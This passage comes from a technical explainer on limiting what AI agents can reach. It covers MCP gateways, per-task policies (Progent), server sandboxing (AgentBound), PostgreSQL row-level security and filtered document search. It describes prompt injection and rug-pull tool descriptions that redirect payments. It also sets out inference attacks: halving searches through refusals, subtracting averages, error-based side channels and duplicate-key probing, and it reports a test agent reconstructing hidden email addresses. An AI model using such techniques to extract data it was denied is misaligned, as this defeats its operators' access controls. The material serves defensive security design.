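A filtered list also goes out of date. Suppose the company withdraws *create_issue* from the mail agent at noon. The model may have read the tool list at 11:55 and still have it in its context at 12:30. In Red Hat's example, the signed header stays valid for 300 seconds, so a header signed just before noon would still list the tool and be valid until almost 12:05. If the gateway checks each call against the current policy, the only consequence of an old list is a refused call, but if it relied on the list, the mail agent could keep filing issues. Zhu and Wang's design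 ties each certificate to the versions of the policy and tool registry it was issued under, so a change to either invalidates the certificate, although their prototype so far has only expiry and revocation.

A server can also change a tool's description after someone has approved it. In a rug pull, the server gives a tool an innocent description until users trust it, then replaces the description with one that contains hidden instructions.

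### Paths around the gateway

Anderson required that a reference monitor always be invoked. Agents can often reach a tool or its data by a route that the gateway does not cover:

- **Built-in tools.** Many agents come with their own shell or file editor, which they use without going through MCP. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, offer their call checker in two forms. One is a proxy that needs no change to the agent but cannot see built-in tools. The other is a library that developers add to the agent's code, and it can check those tools too.
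- **Other MCP requests.** Besides tools, MCP servers can offer documents and prompt templates, and can ask the client's model to generate text. Millstone and colleagues tested only complete tool calls and replies, and note that these other requests, and replies that arrive as a stream, need checks of their own.
- **Direct connections.** An agent that has the tracker's password and can reach it over the network has no need of the gateway. The network should therefore block the direct route.
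- **Unknown fields.** The gateway can remove linked issues only if it knows that replies contain such a field. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output.

The tool server is also a program with its own access to the machine it runs on. A malicious maps server can answer an ordinary request for directions while sending data to an address its author chose, and only the request and the reply pass through the gateway. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore confines the server. Each server comes with a manifest, based on Android app permissions, that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or opening network connections. When the server starts, the user approves the specifics, such as one folder or one web address, and the server then runs in a container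 that blocks everything else. AgentBound does not control which tools an agent sees or which arguments it may send, so a gateway is still needed.

To save developers work, Bühler and colleagues had language models write the manifests. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and drafted five versions, which GPT-5 merged. They processed 296 popular servers twice, once with their own list of capabilities and once with Android's, at a total cost of $99.25. They then sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for review, and about three quarters did not answer. The percentages in the paper imply that 17 developers accepted the manifest and 4 rejected it, so the reported accuracy of 80.9 percent is based on a small, self-selected group.

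Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or about 96 percent, and matched completely for 28 servers. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a capability the server needed, which would stop part of it from working. The other six would give a server more access than it needs.

AgentBound blocked nine attacks in tests with malicious servers. In one, a maps server secretly switched to an address that was not on its approved list. AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within the approved access. In one of these, the description of a tool that told the time contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which the agent would make through a separate wallet tool it was allowed to use. Running servers in containers added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds at startup and less than a millisecond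 to each later operation, so the delay is small for a server that keeps running through a long task.

### Rules written for a single task

The mail agent does the same job every day, so a fixed policy suits it. The internal assistant might summarise one issue in the morning and reorganise a project in the afternoon. A fixed policy that allowed both jobs would let an injected instruction make the assistant reorganise a project while it was summarising the issue.

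Progent has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes rules about tool names and arguments, much like those for the mail agent above. A conventional program applies the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent works, the model can propose changes to the rules. For example, if the agent looks up the user's chat name and finds "alice", the new rules might allow chat messages only to that name.

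The model may have read injected text by then, so Progent does not trust its proposals. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* forbids. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, does the comparison. Limiting chat messages to "alice" passes. Adding permission to send email fails, and someone has to approve it. However badly an attacker misleads the model, the set of allowed calls cannot grow between approvals.

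Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, another set of injection attacks, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many of their real tasks as they did without Progent.

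In these runs Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the reduction came from the policies GPT-4o wrote. The initial policy alone brought attack success on AgentDojo down to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Muruaga later compared Progent with the delegation system described earlier, using the same model and hand-written policies. Progent's weighted average was 1.6 percentage points better, within the 2-point margin Muruaga had set in advance for calling the two equivalent.

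GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better without help. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models were each tested on 20 AgentDojo banking cases, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. The models still attempted some calls the attacker wanted, and the gateway under test blocked seven. But its strict list of approved payees also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent, so the gateway did more harm than good on that benchmark. The test used only one well-known attack, so it is weak evidence of how these models would do against an attacker who adapts to them.

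A tool call can also do harm when the rules permit all its arguments. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the attack success rate to zero, from 46.5 percent with a Gemma model and 44.1 percent with a Llama model. But injected instructions still diverted some payments to the user's existing payees. The rules allowed these payments, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks. Similarly, an outsider could get the mail agent to file a misleading Alder issue through a call that satisfies every rule in its policy.

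Progent also assumes the user's request can be trusted. Anyone can email requests to the mail agent, so a model that wrote rules from them might be following an attacker's instructions. Progent allows fixed rules that the rules for a single task cannot override, and the company would have to rely on those here.

Models also struggle to extract the exact limits that Zhu and Wang's certificates need from a request. The three models they tested identified the kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 percent of cases, but identified the data it applied to in only 18 to 58 percent. In 198 full trials with attack or ambiguous tasks, the gateway carried out no unsafe action, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts for a person to review. In 24 of these, the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch an inflated amount. For instance, if a user asked for an entry of 23.50, a draft for 2,350 could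 reach the reviewer.

None of the 108 trials with harmless tasks finished without review. The gateway produced a draft in 36 of them, and the models sent malformed calls in 67. The slowest 5 percent of trials took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model. The models must have accounted for almost all of this time, because the gateway handled 95 percent of requests in under half a millisecond in tests without a language model. Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules for limits, which would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the share of harmless trials that produced a draft from 33 to 14 percent.

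### Filtering the replies

Millstone and colleagues tested their gateway with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The agents worked on 71 tasks in simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. Some agents had no rules about data, some had six rules in their prompt, and some had those rules plus the gateway.

| | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules and gateway |
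|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt made the agents disclose less in their answers but barely changed what they read. An agent that has read a secret can still pass it on through a later tool call. Having another model review the answers also came too late, because the agent had already read the secret by then. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6 percent of reviewed trials still failed, and the reviews took 930 extra model calls. The gateway makes no model calls, though Millstone and colleagues do not claim that it adds no delay.

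The raw rates overstate the improvement somewhat, because some scenarios had more versions than others. When each scenario counts equally, the gateway reduced failures by 41 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 28 to 55). The fall in completed tasks is also hard to generalize to ordinary work, because only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through unchanged. Twelve asked for something that the policy forbids or holds for approval. The agents completed 90 percent of their attempts at the five unchanged tasks. Millstone and colleagues put together the tasks themselves, and they work for Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of the gateway in production.

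A test on Sonnet 4.6 added the controls one group at a time. Refusing calls and filtering whole records protected 46.7 percent of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4 percent, and masking whole fields and restricting writes raised it to 88.6 percent. Masking passwords and similar text inside the remaining fields brought it to 100 percent. That last step relies on pattern matching, so it could miss a secret in a form the patterns do not cover.

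Even with the gateway, four answers across the study contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents worked out the address from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format.

### What the filter reveals

The tool list can itself reveal a secret. The mail agent can learn that Birch exists from a tool called *export_birch_customers*, or from a description of *search_issues* that gives "Alder" and "Birch" as the possible projects. Red Hat's *Identity based filtering of MCP tool list response*, the design request behind its filter, asks developers to avoid leaking tool names or descriptions that a user should not see. Redpanda's production gateway also removes arguments and fields that the policy forbids from the descriptions of the remaining tools. The mail agent's description of *search_issues* would then mention only Alder.

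Refusals can reveal just as much. Suppose the gateway leaves the check on *get_issue* to the tracker, which looks up the issue first and then decides whether the agent may see it:

| Issue requested | Detailed reply | Uniform reply |
|---|---|---|
| ALDER-1 | The issue | The issue |
| BIRCH-1 | Forbidden | Not available |
| CEDAR-1 (no such project) | Not found | Not available |

If replies distinguish "forbidden" from "not found", the mail agent can find the names of secret projects by guessing. At one call per second, it could try a list of 5,000 likely code names in 83 minutes. Once a "forbidden" reply for BIRCH-1 confirms that Birch exists, the agent can count the project's issues. If it knows the latest issue number is between 1 and 1,024, it asks for BIRCH-513. "Forbidden" means the latest number is at least 513, and "not found" means it is lower. Each call halves the range, so ten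 calls give the exact number, assuming nobody has deleted any issues. By repeating this every day, the agent learns how busy Birch is, which the company had tried to hide by numbering each project's issues separately.

A uniform reply closes this leak as long as the two cases are also alike in everything else the agent can observe. The policy above meets this condition because neither name starts with "ALDER-", so the gateway refuses both without querying the tracker. If issues had random identifiers, the tracker would have to look up each one to find its project, and the lookup time might differ between real and invented issues.

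Even when every refusal is worded the same way, the agent can learn about the policy from which calls succeed. If the gateway refused searches for more than 200 results, the mail agent could find that limit by the same halving method. In general, *n* calls that each end in either success or a uniform refusal can distinguish at most 2ⁿ policies. Zhu and Wang propose eleven refusal codes, which makes twelve outcomes with success and raises the maximum to 12ⁿ. For ten calls, that is about 62 billion policies instead of 1,024. Progent's standard refusal makes probing easier still, since it gives the agent the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. Limiting the number of refused calls would slow the search, as long as the gateway keeps one count across all copies of the mail agent.

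Honest agents need these details. An agent that learns why Progent blocked an email can drop the email and finish the rest of its task. It can use Zhu and Wang's codes to decide whether to ask the user a question or stop repeating the same call. With a uniform refusal, an agent cannot tell a mistyped issue number from a forbidden one and may waste calls trying variations. Millstone and colleagues still give the agent only a general failure message, and record each decision in a log for staff. They also point out that an agent may take a filtered result for a complete one. The mail agent might tell a customer that nobody else has reported a bug when Birch has three reports of it. But warning the agent that some results are missing would reveal that hidden reports exist.

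The company can reduce this problem by explaining refusals using only what the agent already knows. For example, the reply "this agent can use only Alder" helps an honest agent correct its call. It reveals nothing about Birch if the gateway gives the same answer for every other project name, real or invented.

Millstone and colleagues exclude timing channels, cache channels and policy inference by probing from their threat model, so their failure rate of 0.2 percent does not cover an agent that works out the policy from refusals. They do include inference from the results of allowed queries, and one agent in their tests succeeded at this. The gateway hid the email address field from replies but still let the agent search by it. The agent searched for "@partner" and got two rows, then for "yara" and for "singh" and got one row each. The row counts confirmed parts of the hidden addresses, although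 the agent never saw one. Forbidding all searches on hidden fields would also break the gateway's own rules, which often filter by such fields, so the gateway would have to distinguish the agent's search conditions from the policy's.

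## Filtered views of a shared database

A gateway can delete forbidden records from a reply, but it cannot correct a number that the database computed from them. If the mail agent asks for the average fee that customers pay, the reply is a single figure that includes Birch's customers. The database has to exclude those customers before it computes the average, by applying the policy to each row as it runs the query.

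### The same query for two agents

Suppose the company's customer database contains this table, called *customers*:

| name | project | fee |
|---|---|---|
| Aston | Alder | 20,000 |
| Brook | Alder | 30,000 |
| Clay | Alder | 40,000 |
| Dale | Birch | 110,000 |
| Eden | Birch | 100,000 |

Both agents send the same query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
SELECT name, fee FROM customers
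WHERE fee > 25000
```

The internal assistant should get Brook, Clay, Dale and Eden, and the mail agent only Brook and Clay.

The oldest way to do this is with a stored view, a saved query that clients can read as if it were a table. The company could save a query that selects Alder's customers, name it *alder_customers*, and give the mail agent access to that view but not to the underlying table. According to *Rules and Privileges*, in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, the system normally checks access to the table against the rights of the view's owner, so the agent needs no rights to the table itself. A view can also blank out single fields, such as private phone numbers. However, a view cannot control what a permitted reader does with the data. An agent that can create views could build a second one on top of the first and open it to everybody. Withdrawing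 the agent's access would disable the second view, but it would not delete any copy of the data the agent had already made.

With a stored view, the mail agent has to ask for *alder_customers* instead of *customers*. Query modification lets both agents use the same table name. Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described the method for INGRES, an early database system at Berkeley. The database adds the client's restrictions to each query before running it, so the mail agent's query becomes:

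```
SELECT name, fee FROM customers
WHERE (fee > 25000) AND (project = 'Alder')
```

INGRES chose the restrictions based on the columns a query used. It found every rule that let the client read all of those columns together, joined the rules' conditions with OR, and added the result to the query with AND. A rule could therefore let a client see all salaries as long as the query mentioned no names. The added condition can also refer to other tables. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, a doctor asks for patients with flu and gets only the ones that doctor treats, because the rewritten query also uses a table of which doctor treats which patient.

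Rewriting a query can remove more than the policy requires. In one of Stonebraker and Wong's examples, Jones may see the names, managers and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. When he asks for exactly those employees, his query uses the table twice, once for the employees and once for the managers. INGRES restricts both uses, so Jones gets only the employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. If he asks only for names and salaries, he gets the full list he is allowed to see.

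Row-level security is the modern version. The company attaches a policy to the table, and the database applies it to every ordinary query:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY mail_reads_alder ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO mail_agent
  USING (project = 'Alder');
```

A client with no policy sees no rows, so the internal assistant needs a policy of its own. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* lists several ways in which the protection can be weaker than it looks:

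- Superusers and accounts with a special bypass attribute skip the policies, as the agent's credential did in the Supabase demonstration. The table's owner normally skips them too.
- By default, PostgreSQL joins several policies with OR. If somebody later adds a policy that lets every client read customers with fees above 50,000, the mail agent can see Dale and Eden. A policy marked as restrictive, which PostgreSQL joins with AND, would prevent this.
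- Commands that act on a whole table ignore the policies. An agent with the right to truncate *customers* could delete Birch's rows without being able to read them.

A change of rights can also take effect too late to protect new data. PostgreSQL's manual describes a policy that looks up each user's clearance in a second table. Alice lowers Mallory's clearance and, in the same transaction, writes a secret into a row that Mallory could previously read. Meanwhile, Mallory asks to read and lock that row, and her request waits for Alice's transaction to finish. The database then returns the secret to Mallory because it checks the new text against her old clearance, which it read when her query began. Alice can avoid this by lowering the clearance first, waiting for all running transactions to end, and only then writing the secret. An agent with read-only access cannot exploit this gap, because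 locking a row requires the right to update it.

### Silent filtering and wrong averages

Suppose the company gives priority support to customers who pay more than the average fee. Clay writes in to ask whether it qualifies. The mail agent looks up Clay's fee, 40,000, and then asks for the average:

```
SELECT AVG(fee) FROM customers
```

The database adds the condition on Alder and returns 30,000. The agent replies that Clay qualifies and promises priority support. But the average over all five customers is 60,000, so Clay does not qualify. Nothing in the reply shows that the database ran a narrower query than the one the agent sent.

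Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, named this approach the Truman model, a name that recalls the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives in a staged town without knowing it. If *D* is the whole database, *D*ᵤ the part that user *u* may see, and *Q* a query, then the user receives

*Q*(*D*ᵤ) instead of *Q*(*D*)

A query on a filtered view returns the same answer as it would on the full database when it asks only about permitted rows. The answers can differ when it asks for a total, an average, a maximum or whether something is absent. In *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues give the example of Alice, a student who asks for the highest grade in her course. She is allowed to see only her own grades, so the database returns her own highest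 grade, and she may wrongly conclude that she is top of the class.

The alternative is the non-Truman model, in which the database either runs a query unchanged or rejects it. A query is valid if the permitted views contain enough information to answer it exactly. The database would reject the mail agent's query for the average over all customers, but it would accept the same query with "WHERE project = 'Alder'". The agent would then know that the average covers only the Alder project.

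Rizvi and colleagues distinguished two versions of this test. In the stricter version, the views must be enough to answer the query whatever the database contains. In the second, they only have to be enough given what they currently show. Suppose the mail agent may also see the total number of customers. If that total is three, and the agent can see three Alder customers, there are no others, so under the second version the database can safely answer the query about all customers. Once Birch gains a customer, the total becomes four and the database rejects the query. The rejection reveals nothing new, because the agent could have predicted it from the total. The same is true of every rejection under the second version, since the outcome depends only on what the views show.

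The test is hard to compute. Kanza and colleagues point out that deciding whether a set of views can answer a query may take very long, and that for some query languages no procedure can decide every case. Zhang and Mendelzon's *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment* gives an algorithm for the related problem of deciding whether one query's results always fall within another's, given what the views currently show. A practical database would have to limit the queries it accepts or reject some valid ones.

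PostgreSQL follows the Truman model but has a setting that makes it return an error instead of filtering rows. The setting exists for backups, where silently missing rows could be disastrous. It is too strict for the mail agent's daily work, because the error appears whenever a policy applies to the caller, even if the query is limited to Alder's customers.

Giving a stored view a name that describes its contents avoids much of the problem with little effort. If the mail agent has to query *alder_customers*, it can tell that the average covers only Alder. Query modification is convenient because every client can use the same table name, but that shared name also makes its answers misleading. A person who knows the business might notice that 30,000 is too low, but an agent working through its emails has less to compare it with.

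### Recovering one salary from two averages

The company could instead let the mail agent have the true average, on the grounds that one number about many customers reveals little about any of them. Stonebraker and Wong considered four rules for such aggregates, meaning averages, counts, sums and similar results:

1. Allow all of them.
2. Allow those computed from at least some minimum number of rows.
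3. Allow those computed over a whole table, and filter the rest.
4. Filter all of them.

The first rule fails immediately, because a user can ask for the average salary of everyone named Smith. The second rule fails after three queries. In Stonebraker and Wong's sample table, the four employees from Evans onwards in the alphabet earn an average of 19,750, and the three after Evans average about 21,667. Evans therefore earns 4 × 19,750 minus the total for the other three, or 79,000 − 65,000 = 14,000. A minimum of three rows would have allowed every query.

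INGRES offered the third and fourth rules, but the third can leak too. Suppose five people are in a staff table, and a budgeting agent may see four of their salaries. It asks for the average over the whole table, which the rule allows, and gets 62,000. It then asks for the average over everyone whose name comes after "AAAAA" in the alphabet. That condition covers all five people, but because the query now has a condition, the database filters it and returns 60,000 for the four visible people. Two similar queries give the counts, five and four. The hidden salary is

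5 × 62,000 − 4 × 60,000 = 310,000 − 240,000 = 70,000

Stonebraker and Wong noticed that two logically identical queries could get different answers under this rule, and accepted this in exchange for flexibility. They did not discuss what subtracting one answer from the other would reveal. With several people hidden, one pair of queries gives only the total of their salaries. But if a sixth person joins the next day and the average rises from 62,000 to 63,000, the newcomer earns (6 × 63,000) − (5 × 62,000) = 68,000, provided the other salaries stayed the same.

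Counts can also reveal values. In *Database Management Systems*, Ramakrishnan and Gehrke describe a database of sailors that answers only aggregate queries. Somebody who knows that Joe is the oldest sailor can find his age by asking how many sailors are older than a given age, and changing that age until the answer is one.

Two permitted views can also together reveal something that each hides alone. Kanza and colleagues describe one view that lists students with their grades and another that lists courses with their grades, meant to conceal who takes which course. If only one student in the university received a 78, anyone who reads both views can tell which course that student took. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied how hard it is to protect a database against users who combine a series of answers this way.

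The fourth rule stops the salary calculations because hidden salaries never enter the arithmetic, but it also gave the mail agent the wrong average. A database that receives such queries must therefore leak some information, give some misleading answers, or refuse some of the queries.

### Conditions that run in the wrong order

Stonebraker and Wong argued that once the database has rewritten a query, it can run the new query with no further concern for protection. This is true only if testing a condition on a row has no effect beyond keeping or dropping the row. Modern databases let clients use functions in their conditions, and a function can print its input or fail with an error. What the client learns then depends on which condition the database tests first.

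A database normally applies a query's conditions in the order it estimates to be fastest. The PostgreSQL manual shows how a client can exploit this with a view that hides phone numbers beginning with 412. The client writes a function that prints whatever it receives and always returns true, and declares that it takes almost no work to run. The client then selects all rows from the view for which the function returns true. The database runs the function before the slower test for 412, so the function prints every number in the table, including the hidden ones. The rows returned by the query are still correctly filtered.

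Forbidding clients to define functions isn't enough, because built-in functions can also leak data. The mail agent could query *alder_customers* for rows whose name, converted to a number, equals 1, while skipping the three names it already knows. If the database tests this condition before the view's own, it tries to convert "Dale", fails, and returns an error message that quotes the name.

Even an error that quotes no data reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the agent asks for rows in which the square root of 500,000 minus the fee is greater than zero. A database cannot take the square root of a negative number, so the query fails if the database tests any customer whose fee is above 500,000. The agent can find the highest fee, Dale's 110,000, by changing the limit with the same halving method that revealed the number of Birch's issues. This takes 20 queries if fees are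 whole numbers up to 1,048,576.

Kabra, Ramamurthy and Sudarshan (2006) identified this as a weakness of most systems that replaced tables with filtered views. They defined what makes a query plan, the steps a database follows to run a query, safe when the query uses such functions, and developed ways to generate safe plans.

PostgreSQL uses a similar defence. Row-level security checks the policy before the client's own conditions, and a stored view marked as a security barrier likewise applies its own filter first. The only exception is for functions marked "leakproof", which can run earlier. They have no side effects and never raise an error that depends on their input, so running them on a hidden row reveals nothing. Many equality tests qualify, but division does not, because it fails when the divisor is zero.

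The safe order can be slow. An index lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table, but PostgreSQL can't use one on a protected table if the comparison it needs is not leakproof, since that would mean running the comparison on hidden rows. Stonebraker and Wong had expected the added conditions to add almost no overhead and sometimes to speed up a query. According to the PostgreSQL manual, views with the barrier may perform far worse than ordinary ones, so the barrier is off by default.

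Even with the barrier, clients may learn about hidden rows from how the database runs a query. PostgreSQL can show a client the plan for a query, and it chooses the plan using statistics about the whole table. The plan and the running time can therefore reveal roughly how many hidden rows there are, or which values are common among them. PostgreSQL's documentation says that if such covert channels are a concern, "it is probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all". Few companies could follow that advice, but it shows that the database's developers don't claim filtering prevents these leaks.

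### What a failed insert reveals

A client that can write as well as read can learn about hidden rows from the checks that keep a database consistent. Much of the research on database access control left this out because it considered only clients that read.

Suppose the company lets the mail agent add new Alder customers, and customer names must be unique. The agent tries to add a customer called Dale and gets a duplicate-name error, because a hidden Birch row already has that name. The agent can see no customer called Dale, so it can infer that Dale is a customer of a project it cannot see. If the insert succeeds, the agent can undo it and try another name.

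References between tables leak in the same way. A foreign key is a rule that a value in one table must exist in another. For instance, every row in a table of contacts might have to name an existing customer. If the agent can add contacts, it can try to add one for Dale, and the insert succeeds only if Dale is in *customers*.

PostgreSQL deliberately exempts both checks from row-level security. If the uniqueness check ignored hidden rows, the table could end up with two customers called Dale, and if the reference check ignored them, a permitted change could fail or leave a broken link. According to the manual, developers should design their tables with these leaks in mind. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Row security* page also warns about triggers, which are functions that run automatically when a row changes. The consistency checks can set off a trigger on rows that its author isn't allowed to see,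 so anyone who can create a trigger can in effect bypass the policy.

During the feature's development, one contributor to pgsql-hackers, PostgreSQL's developer mailing list, called this kind of leak "not avoidable in principle" but minor, because an attacker has to guess each value exactly. How much protection that gives depends on how hard the value is to guess. A random 20-digit customer number would be practically impossible to guess. Company names are much easier, since an outsider can supply a list of likely ones and an agent can try them all.

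begriffs open source's *CREATE POLICY*, a copy of a page from PostgreSQL's manual, gives two remedies. The company can prevent clients from making any change whose success or failure would depend on a hidden value, or it can use generated keys that mean nothing outside the database. With a random number as the key, and no rule that names must be unique, the mail agent can add its own Dale without an error. The database then no longer prevents duplicates, so staff might find two rows for one company and have to work out whether they belong together.

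### Different rows under the same key

Sometimes the key has to contain real information, such as which server is booked and for what day. Suppose the company has a test server called Atlas, which only one project can book each day, and the mail agent makes bookings for Alder's outside partners. Birch has booked Atlas for Friday, in a row the agent cannot see. If a partner asks for Friday and the database refuses the booking, the agent learns that some hidden project has the server that day.

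Military databases, which hold data at several levels of secrecy, had the same problem. They used polyinstantiation, which lets a table hold several rows under what looks like one key and shows each user only the rows at their own level or below. In Ramakrishnan and Gehrke's example, a table of boats contains a secret boat number 101. A user with a lower clearance who tries to add a boat with that number would normally get an error and learn that a secret one exists. If the database treats the secrecy level as part of the key, "101, secret" and "101, confidential" are different keys, so both rows can exist.

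Applied to the server, this gives the following table:

| Server | Day | Level | Booked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Friday | Restricted | Birch |
| Atlas | Friday | Open | Alder partner |

The mail agent sees only the second row. Because its insert succeeded, the agent has learned nothing about Birch, which closes the uniqueness leak. But there is only one server, and two teams expect to use it on Friday.

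The same problem arises in reverse if the partner books Friday first and a manager then enters an urgent booking for Birch. If the database replaced the partner's row, the mail agent would see the row disappear and could guess why. The database therefore keeps the partner's row and adds Birch's above it, and somebody has to resolve the conflict by other means.

Staff and programs with full access now have to know which row is true. A report that counts bookings will count the Friday booking twice. Any reference to "Atlas, Friday" in another table has to specify which of the two rows is meant. The ambiguity is worse with customers, because the database doesn't show whether two rows for Dale are two companies with the same name, two contracts with one company, or one true entry and one false one.

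The company could avoid the double booking with a cover story, a false row written for clients with less access. When Birch books Atlas, the company also adds an open row that says "maintenance". The mail agent sees that Friday is taken, but sees no sign of a hidden project, and offers the partner Saturday.

The agent is now passing on false information. A partner who asks what the maintenance was for will get either a refusal or another invention. The false row must also agree with everything else the agent can see. If Alder's documents include a maintenance log with no entry for Friday, the cover story draws attention to the booking it was meant to hide. Researchers have developed formal methods for databases that protect secrets by refusing to answer, lying, or doing both. These methods have to keep track of earlier answers, because a lie that is convincing alone may contradict one of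 them.

For the server, a row that says only "unavailable" may be better. The label is true, and it reveals little if the company also uses it for real maintenance and other ordinary closures. If only Birch's bookings produced such rows, the mail agent would soon learn what they meant.

### Giving an agent a query tool

The tool an agent uses to reach the database determines how many of these leaks it can exploit. A tool that accepts free-form SQL gives the agent the most freedom. The agent can answer questions nobody anticipated, but it can also deliberately write conditions that fail, request query plans and subtract averages. Row-level security is essential here, and the way the tool connects matters as much as the policy. To save connections, many applications log in to the database with one powerful account and switch to a weaker role before each query. In PostgreSQL, a client that can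 send any SQL can also send the command that switches back. The mail agent should therefore have its own login, with no stronger role to switch back to.

By default, every login can also read PostgreSQL's catalogue of the database's structure, which includes table names and the text of the policies. Like a tool's name, a table name such as *birch_invoices* would reveal the project, and so would a policy with the condition "project is not Birch". The condition "project is Alder" reveals nothing new to the mail agent, and it also hides any confidential project that the company starts later.

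The other kind of tool runs a fixed query and lets the agent fill in only a value. For example, *find_customer* could take a name and run this:

```
SELECT name, fee FROM alder_customers
WHERE name = $1
```

The tool sends the agent's text to the database separately from the query, as the value of *$1*, so the database always treats it as a name. If an injected email makes the agent enter "Dale OR project = Birch", the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The agent cannot choose the condition, call a function or request a query plan. A second tool could return the average fee under the name *average_alder_fee*, so the agent would know which fees the average covers. This would have prevented the false promise to Clay.

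Fixed queries don't stop writes from leaking information. If customer names must be unique, an agent that tries to add Dale will get an error and learn that Dale already exists, however carefully the tool's developer wrote the query. The tool could hide the database's error and reply "request received" in every case, leaving staff to deal with duplicates. This works only if the agent can't check later whether the new customer appeared in its view.

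Error messages from free-form SQL need similar care, because an agent needs them to correct its mistakes. The tool can safely pass on syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, because the database finds these before it looks at any table. It should replace errors that arise while the query runs with one fixed message, since those may depend on hidden rows. PostgreSQL reports "permission denied" for a forbidden table that exists and a different error for a table that doesn't, so the tool should give the same reply to both.

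A handful of fixed queries is probably enough for the mail agent, which answers a narrow range of questions from strangers. The internal assistant has more varied work and may need free-form SQL. It may also see every project, so fewer rows need to be hidden from it. But when it works for an employee without access to Birch, the connection should also apply that employee's restrictions.

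## Filtered search over shared documents

Many answers customers need are in documents rather than tables. Someone who writes "the app forgets me overnight" may need the manual page on session expiry, which shares no words with the complaint. The company's document search therefore has to match text by meaning, and it must not return anything about Birch to the mail agent.

### From a question to ten passages

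Agents commonly search documents by a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. A program splits every document into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A vector database stores the vectors in an index, along with the text and a record of who may read it.
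4. When the agent searches, the same model turns the query into a vector, and the database looks for the passages with the nearest vectors.
5. The search tool puts the text of the nearest passages, say ten, into the agent's context.

Access control has to act before the last step, because the agent may repeat anything in its context.

Comparing the query with every vector gives exact results but is slow for large collections. Many databases instead use HNSW, an index that links each vector to others near it. A search starts at a fixed entry point and keeps moving to neighbours closer to the query, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. With a longer list, the search finds more of the nearest passages but takes more time.

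### Where to put the filter

Suppose the company has 100,000 passages and the mail agent may read 4,000 of them, or 4 percent. The simplest method is to search the whole index and then drop the forbidden passages. If the permitted ones are spread evenly, a list of 100 candidates contains about four of them, so an agent that asked for ten gets only about four. The database must retrieve about 250 candidates (10 ÷ 0.04) to find ten permitted passages, and about 2,500 to find 100.

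Filtering during the search avoids collecting candidates only to throw them away. But a search that follows only links between permitted passages can get stuck, because the path from one Alder passage to another may go through Birch passages. ACORN, an index based on HNSW, takes filters into account when it builds the links, which keeps the permitted passages better connected.

The company could also build a separate index for Alder. Every candidate would then be permitted, and with only 4,000 passages the database could compare the query with all of them. The internal assistant still needs the full index, so the Alder index adds 4,000 vectors, or 4 percent more memory. The increase is small because there is only one restricted view. With separate indexes for a hundred roles whose documents overlap, the database would have to store a passage once for every role that may read it.

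| | Completeness | Speed | Memory | Still shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Misses passages unless the candidate list is long | Slow for clients who may read little | One index | Index, candidate list, statistics |
| Filter during the search | Good if permitted passages are well linked | Usually faster | One index, often with extra links | Index, statistics |
| Separate index per role | Best | Fast | A copy of each passage per role | The machine |

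### Partitioning by role

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HONEYBEE*, sought a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. Their system, HoneyBee, starts with all documents in a single partition. It repeatedly takes the largest partition that serves more than one role and moves roles out of it into a new partition. At each step it picks the role whose move should save the most search time per unit of added memory. If both partitions need a document, HoneyBee stores a copy in each. It stops when the memory budget runs out. The database then uses a small table to look up which partitions to search for each user.

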